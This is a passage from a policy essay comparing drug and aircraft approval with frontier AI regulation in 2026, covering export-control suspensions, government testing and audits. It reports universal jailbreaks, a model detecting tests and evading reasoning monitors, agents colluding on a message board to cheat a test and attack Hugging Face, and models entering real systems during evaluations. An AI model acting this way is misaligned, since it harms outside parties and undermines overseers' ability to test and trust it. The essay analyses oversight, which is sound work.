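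The effect on what chatbots say is harder to separate from that of China's older censorship laws, which would have applied anyway. In January 2025, *Wired* compared versions of a DeepSeek model and found that the company's own app blocked some answers that people could get by running the model elsewhere, though other biases remained in the model itself. Some of the redesign is therefore in the filters that a company adds around a model for the Chinese public.

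The rules also leave out any model that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train a much more capable system and use it internally without filing anything.

### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

A developer can release a general-purpose model in the EU without prior approval. The AI Act's strictest duties for such models apply to those that pose "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations does. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that the model will cross it. The notice may therefore be due before training ends, earlier than any other legal requirement described here.

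The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to do this. Companies that sign it write a general safety framework, and then a report on each model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must send the report to the Commission's AI Office by the time they release the model, or up to 15 working days later if they send an interim version. The report is much like a safety case and has the same weakness, which is that the people who write it want to release the model.

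OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must find their own way to show that they comply.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company can release a model without waiting for the Commission's approval, but it knows the Commission could act against the model later.

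There is little public evidence that these duties have changed or delayed a model. The full reports are confidential, and the enforcement powers are only four months old. In May 2024, more than a year before the code, most of the companies that signed it had promised at an international summit in Seoul to write safety frameworks. The code probably made those promises more specific and harder to abandon.

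### Voluntary testing in Britain and the United States

Developers give Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models by agreement, and its staff look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards. The American equivalent, a Commerce Department centre then called CAISI and since renamed CAISSI, made its first such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Its tests focus on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at another law firm, describes the British government's role in testing as more established than the American government's.

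Some of these tests have changed products. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a session about half the time and impersonate the user on other sites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the product before release but found the flaws only after it, so the case shows that outside testing is useful but not that it needs to happen before release.

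Anthropic gave a better example the same month. Government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's safeguards on many subjects, and the company restructured its safeguards in response instead of just blocking that method. The testers had access to prototypes of the safeguards before release. Both companies benefit from appearing cooperative, but they have little reason to invent faults in their own products.

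In its trends report of December 2025, the British institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though safeguards had improved. Experts needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

The institute can do this work only while companies cooperate, because British law does not require developers to give it their models. Reports in September 2026 suggested that it might not receive new ones.

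### Mythos and the June order

At the start of his second term, President Trump revoked an order that required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. His administration's attitude changed after April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not release it to the public, according to The Information. Davis Wright Tremaine says partners reportedly used it to find thousands of vulnerabilities in widely used programs.

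By early May there were reports that the White House planned to vet new models. In *Rapid Response* (2026), an episode of the Scaling Laws podcast, former White House adviser Dean Ball discussed how Mythos had changed the administration's view of AI risk and why the president lacked clear legal authority to vet models. The White House prepared an order and invited AI executives to the signing, then abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

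Trump signed a version with a limit of 30 days on 2 June. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary process:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
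2. The developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days end with the model's release to partners, not its release to the public. The order doesn't limit how long a model can stay with partners, so a developer can't tell from it how long the public release could be delayed. It also has no provision on a developer's internal use of a covered model.

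One clause states that nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Within ten days, the Commerce Department imposed a licensing requirement on Anthropic under a different law.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

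Three days later, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes' notice. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide.

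Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replies that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code. If that is right, the suspension kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and the government did not publish its evidence or, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the directive itself.

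Lutnick relied on the law that controls exports of sensitive technology. One provision covers emerging technologies essential to national security. Another lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because its product might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in this argument. The department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled technology. It had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive cancelled.

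The dispute ended before a court had to decide it. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. He said officials had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the method Amazon found in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. This is the same trade-off the FDA faces between approving bad drugs and delaying good ones. The government's intervention probably led Anthropic to build the classifier sooner, though the company might have built one anyway after hearing from Amazon.

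According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The public knows almost nothing else about the government's findings. If CAISI did think the original safeguards were that strong, its view is hard to reconcile with the suspension.

The company had also worked with the US government and the British institute before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that they and other testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. It argues that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is not currently possible, and that withdrawing models over a narrow jailbreak would stop every developer from releasing anything. The government could answer that some narrow jailbreaks are dangerous, so the argument needs an agreed measure of severity.

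Anthropic has proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, a scale that would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon method would score low on the first criterion if weaker models can do the same things. A published scale like this would at least have given both sides specific criteria to debate.

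### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

While Anthropic's models were offline, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. According to Quartz, both OpenAI and the administration considered the model about as capable as Mythos 5.

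OpenAI agreed and began the limited preview on 26 June. The Information reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was the best way to get a wide release as soon as possible. But the company publicly objected to such review becoming the long-term default. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Restricts Access to Latest AI Models at US Government Request*, it said the process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

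CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. By 8 July the company had what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes as a green light, and it released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day.

This case meets the test of early influence better than any other in the United States in 2026. Most customers got the model about two weeks later than they would have in an ordinary launch. OpenAI attributed the limited preview to the government's request and said it would have preferred not to stagger the release. Outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made anyone safer, because neither the government nor OpenAI published what CAISI found or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result.

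By contrast, Anthropic restricted its own model, Mythos, in April, nearly two months before the order existed. Some of the caution people now credit to the government therefore began with the developers.

### How a voluntary scheme came to work like approval

The June order did not create the compulsory testing or the veto that Carpenter and Ezell consider essential to approval. But its clause ruling out a licensing requirement covers only any powers that part of the order might create, so the Commerce Department could still use export law. The letter to Anthropic showed that the department could shut down a model worldwide in an afternoon.

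OpenAI received its request less than two weeks later. It could have refused, and a court might eventually have agreed that export law doesn't apply. But refusing would have risked an abrupt shutdown of unknown length after customers had started to rely on the model, which would have been much more disruptive than a planned delay of a few weeks. The government therefore didn't need to threaten anyone. When Trump signed the order, Davis Wright Tremaine had warned that officials might use the access period to impose such "soft mandates".

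Companies also have less obvious reasons to cooperate. Levi and colleagues point out that companies that stay out of the scheme may find it harder to win government contracts or to become trusted partners for other developers' models.

The process still lacked much of what makes real approval tolerable to companies. The FDA gives drug companies guidance, deadlines and reasons for a refusal, but OpenAI had none of these. An approved drug also stays on sale unless new information emerges, whereas Fable 5 went offline within three days despite weeks of government testing beforehand. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute and through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

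Mayer Brown raises the broader concern that if remote use of a model counts as an export, the Commerce Department could apply the same reasoning to many other online AI services, including ordinary security tools that look for flaws in software. The government may have meant to address only a few unusually dangerous models, but other companies can't tell that from a letter that wasn't addressed to them.

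### The secret framework and the public accord

The administration finished its framework for the voluntary process at the beginning of August, around the 60-day deadline. Companies went to Washington on 4 August to discuss it, but the White House had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, CBS News reported.

There is a reasonable case for keeping part of the review process secret. If developers knew the NSA's exact test questions, they could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review. The questions might also reveal which attacks worry the government most. The case is weaker for withholding how long a review may take, who makes the final decision and whether a company can appeal. Unless those rules are public, outsiders can't check that officials treat competitors alike.

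On 29 September Trump announced a second arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. Its voluntary commitments cover internal safety controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Axios's reporter summed up the terms as asking companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

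The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed some with the president's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and say which technical safety controls it will introduce and when |
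| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum standards of its own for those controls and, if possible, to have independent board members meet to check that it is complying |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will arrive a month before the companies must have any standards to audit against, and the companies will write those standards themselves. A good auditor could still make a difference by insisting on evidence, and outsiders can at least verify that a company has hired one. But a company can meet all these deadlines without delaying or changing a model.

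### The testers move closer to the White House

CAISSI would be the obvious body to check whether the companies keep their promises, but it is poorly equipped to do so. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Burke, 2026) reports that its new director lost the job in April within days of being hired, and that the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been running both. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has stopped publishing reports on the models it tests, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

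CAISI's earlier reports were informative. In September 2025 it found that one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The US government had an interest in making a Chinese competitor look bad, but CAISI published its methods, so other researchers could check the result. They can't check its verdicts on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6.

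In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. The officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Both offices asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. In November Burke wrote that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

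Critics told Burke that findings about cyberattacks or biological weapons might now be changed or played down to please the president or the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan experts to make these decisions. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. The testers may come to depend on politicians who want American AI companies to win, much as the regulator of the 737 MAX depended too much on the manufacturer. A published report would give some protection against pressure from politicians or companies, because anyone who altered its conclusions would risk being found out.

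### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace these arrangements with a law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with bipartisan support. It would put more duties on larger developers, which would have to publish descriptions of their models, manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors' summary emphasises transparency and outside evaluation, and does not include a power to hold back a model among the bill's main features.

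Senate negotiators have considered going further. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. An earlier Senate bill, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is closer to the FDA's system. It would make developers submit their most advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and fine them at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without taking part.

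Who tests a model matters as much as whether the government can block its release. Private auditors could grow with the industry and would not depend on CAISI's small budget, but a developer that selects and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Government testers avoid that problem and can use classified information about threats, but they would need far more staff than CAISI has if every major release had to wait for them.

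Both the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would also limit the states' role. The House sponsors want uniform national standards, and the Senate draft would override state AI laws. This could strengthen or weaken regulation, depending on what a federal law replaced. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report on new models at release. Since January 2026, they have also had to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, which is a developer's use of its own models within the company. The president's June order has no such requirement, so a federal law that overrode California's without including one would leave the authorities knowing less about models before release.

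None of these proposals is likely to take effect soon. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

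## Which tools fit frontier AI

Drug approval and aircraft certification worked under conditions that frontier AI meets only in part. Six of them matter most:

1. The regulator can define the product, and the product stays the same after the review.
2. Tests before sale predict the harm the product does in use.
3. The harm comes after the gate, the point at which the regulator says yes or no.
4. The regulator can stop the product at the gate.
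5. The regulator has the staff, access and independence to judge the evidence.
6. The review takes less time than the product stays current.

Carpenter and Ezell drew up a similar list of conditions for approval from the FDA's history and concluded that frontier AI may not yet meet them, though they think this could change. They think the biggest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing and release, and the lack of established warning signs of catastrophe.

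### A product that keeps changing

A drug molecule is the same in every pill, so the FDA can pool the experience of thousands of patients. An AI model's behaviour, however, depends partly on what people do with it after its developer trains it. They can fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples) or connect it to software that lets it browse the web and run programs, so a fault that one customer reports may not exist in another customer's version. Either change can also make the model more dangerous, and the regulator then has to decide whether the result is a new product.

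The company that changes a model is often different from the one that trained it. Carpenter and Ezell expect such companies to have less expertise than the developer and less information about the model, so a regulator could not simply ask them to repeat the developer's tests.

Lawmakers have mostly relied on a proxy, such as the EU's computation threshold, rather than defining dangerous models directly. Officials can apply such a threshold before training begins, but it becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as training methods improve. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a proposal for approving frontier models in stages, gives an example of how fast this happens. Gopher, which Salvador calls the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters outperformed it.

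The change control plans that the FDA accepts for medical AI would help with updates. A regulator could agree in advance that a developer may add a new safety filter without another review if the model passes certain tests. The developer would still need a new review before letting the model control other software. This works only for changes that the developer can foresee.

### What 10,000 clean test runs can show

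Suppose a regulator tests a model in 10,000 simulated conversations and finds no serious failure. By the 3/*n* rule, it can be 95% confident that the model fails in fewer than 3 conversations in 10,000. This is a good way to find common faults, because a model that failed once in 1,000 conversations would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing the test without a failure.

The result is much less reassuring if 300 million people each have one conversation a day with the model. A rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 90,000 failures a day. A model that failed once in a million conversations would have a 99% chance of passing the test but would still fail 300 times a day. To show that failures probably happen less than once a day, the regulator would need 900 million clean runs.

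That many runs may be feasible for AI, though three billion flight hours never will be for an aircraft. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for signs that models had gained access to the internet. People could not read all 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan flagged, so the company had its own model, Claude, review them. The result therefore depends on how well Claude judges other AI systems.

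The calculation also assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones, but people who want to misuse a model keep trying until something works. Levy and Perl propose that a regulator set an acceptable failure rate for a stated range of inputs, and that testers measure whether the system meets it. Their method excludes deliberate attacks, and they demonstrate it on an automatic braking system, which faces a much narrower range of situations than a chatbot. They cite research in which small changes to a prompt's wording made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

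A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, running more tests gives no more assurance about how it will behave in use.

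Testers also look mainly for dangers they have already thought of, and nobody can list everything a frontier model might do. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing to the stress tests before the 2008 crisis, when financial regulators did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

Even measuring known abilities has become hard. Before the release of Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but had too few difficult tasks to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend in earlier models. METR's confidence in an earlier model, Opus 4.6, rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). That is reasonable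 evidence, but a regulator deciding before release would not have it.

### Harm before release

From 7 to 13 July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the test's scoring system worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5%.

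In the same week, the US government cleared GPT-5.6 for public release. Even a strict release review could not have stopped the internal model, because it was not up for release. A review of OpenAI's training might have stopped it. The company has since said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so an inspector with access to training records could have had about two months' warning.

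The tests that regulators want can themselves cause harm. Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the models connected. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four. Britain's AI Security Institute has also reported an incident from its testing of Mythos 5. Any law that requires more testing should therefore specify how testers must contain the models.

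Theft is another risk before release. Carpenter and Ezell point out that an abandoned drug poses little danger on a shelf, whereas someone who steals a model can run it immediately. Internal deployment is also risky, especially when a developer uses its model to build the next one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating research.

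Outsiders can examine internal deployment if companies give them access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally. A regulator could require such an assessment before a developer gives staff a much more capable model.

### Models that a government cannot recall

A government can order a developer to switch off a model that runs on the developer's own servers, as the US government showed in June. It can also anticipate large training runs, because they need huge data centres full of specialised chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. It proposes that governments let companies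 accumulate the newest chips only if they accept oversight, and refuse to export those chips to countries without a certified system of regulation.

Open-weight models are harder to control than closed ones. Their developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download a copy and remove its safeguards. No regulator can recall all the copies, so a review before publication is more valuable for these models than for others. But the review binds only developers within the regulator's reach, and a foreign company that gives its model away doesn't need any country's permission to sell it. Controls on chips could slow the training of such a model, but they have much less effect once people can download it, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

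Carpenter and Ezell worry that strict rules in one country will drive development to others. But they also point out that Europe long had weaker drug rules than the United States and then moved towards the American standard. A large market can also lead companies that want to sell there to meet its standards.

### Licensing under the US constitution

An American developer could challenge a licensing law as a restriction on free speech. Mark and Scher think a carefully written law would probably survive. They compare a model's weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, which communicates instructions to a machine rather than ideas to people. Training algorithms are more likely to be protected as speech, because engineers write, read and discuss them.

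The comparison comes from a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence to publish an encryption program. The courts sided with him because he was using the program to communicate with other researchers, but the case did not set a binding precedent. Mark and Scher also expect courts to protect text that people produce with AI. A law that required tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon would therefore be easier to defend in court than one that required tests of its political answers, as China's rules do.

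How a regulator decides matters as much as what it tests. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a film censorship case, that a licensing body must decide quickly and that courts must be able to review its decision promptly. The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had no published reasons or deadline, so it would be a poor model for a law. Mark and Scher add that Congress would have to pass new legislation, because courts are unlikely to let an agency claim such a large power under an old statute. They also fear that ordinary agency rulemaking is too slow for AI.

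Marketing a product triggers the FDA's rules. The AI Now Institute suggests that regulating a product's sale instead may carry less constitutional risk. For AI, a rule triggered by sale would not cover a developer that publishes its model's weights for free.

### Safety cases and outside auditors

A regulator with few staff could require a safety case from each developer and have independent auditors examine it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is close to being one. The company divides its argument about misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims its developer did not intend, into eight claims and supports several of them with narrower ones. One claim is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. The company bases this partly on its experience with earlier models. British engineers made a similar argument from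 the Nimrod aircraft's long service record, and it proved disastrously wrong. Anthropic does list the argument's limitations, including the possibility that models detect tests more often than it believes. It also describes a review before internal deployment, and a regulator could require its own approval at that point.

Outside experts can find weaknesses in a company's risk assessment, as METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that the company's methods would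 detect a higher risk. If they are right, the company could also conclude that the risk from a more dangerous model was low.

The October reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. In November METR had much more access, but the public got less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. That is a legitimate worry, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement. A regulator with a legal right to the full version could check that judgement.

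Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff, is socially close to the company, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its critical findings suggest that these ties have not stopped it from criticising the companies, but they don't show whether a more distant auditor would have been harsher. AI oversight is also much smaller than bank oversight. Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, while the Commerce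 Department's AI testing centre has only a small budget.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out four levels of audit assurance. The first matches the best current practice. They recommend that the leading developers soon adopt the second, which would give auditors more private information and have them examine the whole company, including its security and internal deployment. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company at the fourth level, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper also proposes a nonprofit body to supervise auditors under government-approved standards, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in more auditing, though the supervision and waiting periods would restrict them too.

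### Reviews that go out of date

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If the FDA's ten-month review target had applied to GPT-5.6, the regulator would still have been reviewing it when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-6.2 Astra. The 30-day limit in the president's June order fits this pace better, but it gives testers little time to develop a new test if the old ones prove too easy.

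Updates can also make a finding obsolete without a new release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and use software to monitor its models continuously. A serious incident or major release would prompt another review. The regulator would not have to start again with each model, but the company would have to give it permanent access.

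### Two readings of the FDA

Carpenter and Ezell do not recommend copying today's FDA, which took most of a century to develop. The 1906 drug law let the government act against products already on sale. Decades later, companies had to notify the government before selling a new drug, and later still they needed its approval. Better testing methods made these requirements workable. Governments could likewise start by requiring AI developers to register models, share test results and report incidents. They could then use what they learn to decide whether requiring approval would work.

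This is sensible if the early failures are small enough to learn from, but Carpenter and Ezell admit that the worst harms might be impossible to recover from. Reporting rules also need enforcement. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after about five years companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

The AI Now Institute views the FDA more favourably. It argues that the agency's greatest achievement was to make companies produce knowledge about drugs that they otherwise had little reason to produce. AI developers might likewise learn more about how their models work if they had to explain them before selling them. The institute also wants developers to prove that their products are useful, because nobody can weigh a product's risks against its benefits until the benefits have been measured.

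The institute thinks the FDA's methods suit particular applications much better than the general-purpose models underneath them. A hospital can test whether software improves the diagnosis of one disease, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test it against. For those models, the institute suggests studying how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system and, at a minimum, requiring developers to document their training data.

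The institute acknowledges that regulation can reduce competition between drug companies, but it says little about the harm from delay and does not weigh the lives that approved drugs save against those lost while patients wait. Peltzman and his critics disagreed for good reasons about the size of that loss, but a case for approval has to include it. For AI, the equivalent would be software flaws that defenders could have fixed sooner, or medical research that scientists could have finished. A two-week delay would probably do little harm of either kind, but a ten-month delay could take up most of the time before a better model replaces the one under review.

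### Approval from training onward

Salvador's proposal deals directly with harm before release. He adapts the FAA's type certificate to AI and imagines a new federal regulator for models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer would go through five stages:

1. While planning a model, it tells the regulator how much computation it expects to use.
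2. It applies for permission to train. The application describes the model, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centres, and predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training.
3. During training, it tests the model at those points. The regulator checks the results and can pause the training if the model is far more capable than predicted. Meanwhile, the two sides agree on the requirements for release and the tests that will show whether the model meets them.
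4. After training, the developer runs the tests and submits its evidence. The regulator has full access to the model, repeats some of the tests and can add its own.
5. If the model passes, the regulator specifies how the developer may use or sell it and what monitoring must continue.

A developer would need permission for internal deployment as well as public release. Planning the final tests during training would save time. Companies would have a reason to forecast a model's abilities accurately, since overestimating them would mean paying for unnecessary security and underestimating them would risk a pause. METR could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities, which suggests that such forecasts would be difficult. But METR also found that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend, so a regulator might at least notice a large jump.

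The proposal depends on requirements that nobody has yet written. The FAA can demand that emergency lights last at least ten minutes, but no comparable list of requirements would show that a general-purpose model is safe. Salvador recognises this and suggests starting with broad principles. He also assumes that developers release a new generation of models every one to two years, and that changing a model after testing would mean repeating a large sample of the tests. At the pace of releases in 2026, this retesting could keep a regulator permanently behind unless it had agreed limits for routine updates with developers beforehand.

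Salvador relies heavily on the FAA's success, citing a figure of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure leaves out the people who died abroad in the two 737 MAX crashes. An AI regulator could easily come to depend on developers' expertise, as the FAA depended on Boeing's. The Hugging Face incident raises a similar doubt about his recommendation to run risky tests in isolated environments, because OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in separate ones.

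### How each tool fits

Staged certification covers more of the risks than any other tool, but it needs standards and staff that do not yet exist. Notification before training needs far fewer of both, so governments could introduce it sooner. The table compares all the tools against the six conditions.

| Tool | Conditions that frontier AI meets | Conditions that it does not meet | Change in design that would help |
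|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon scanning | Scanners need neither a fixed product nor a power to stop it | Developers keep their plans secret, and models arrive within months | Give scanners confidential access to training plans and forecasts of ability |
| Technology assessment | Assessors can study several models and their effects together | A full study can take longer than a model stays current, and assessors often cannot demand evidence | Publish short updates, grant a right to information, and name an official who must respond |
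| Moratorium | Few companies can train frontier models, and governments can detect the largest training runs | Lawmakers struggle to define what must stop, and foreign developers can continue | Use a narrow trigger, such as a failure of containment, and have outsiders check the condition for restarting |
| Regulatory sandbox | A trial with real users can reveal harm that laboratory tests miss | Developers that can already sell freely have little reason to join, and a trial does not cover earlier harm | Use it for specific applications, contain the system tightly, and publish what the developer changed |
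| Notification | The main developers are known, and a short notice period need not delay release | Officials may lack the staff to judge a file or the power to object | Require notice before training and internal deployment, with a minimum set of test results |
| Clearance by equivalence | A comparison with an earlier model can be quick | A small change can add a dangerous ability, and the earlier model may itself be poorly understood | Limit it to routine updates agreed in advance, and compare each one with the version that the regulator first reviewed |
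| Certification | Training has stages at which a regulator can inspect a model and stop the work | Nobody has written adequate safety requirements, and the regulator would depend on the developer's expertise | Put gates before training and internal deployment, require safety cases, and use auditors that the developer does not choose |
| Approval | A regulator can withhold permission for a model that runs on the developer's servers | Tests predict harm poorly, much of the danger comes before release, and a long review can outlast the model | Start with defined uses such as medicine. For frontier models, set short deadlines in law, publish reasons and allow appeals |
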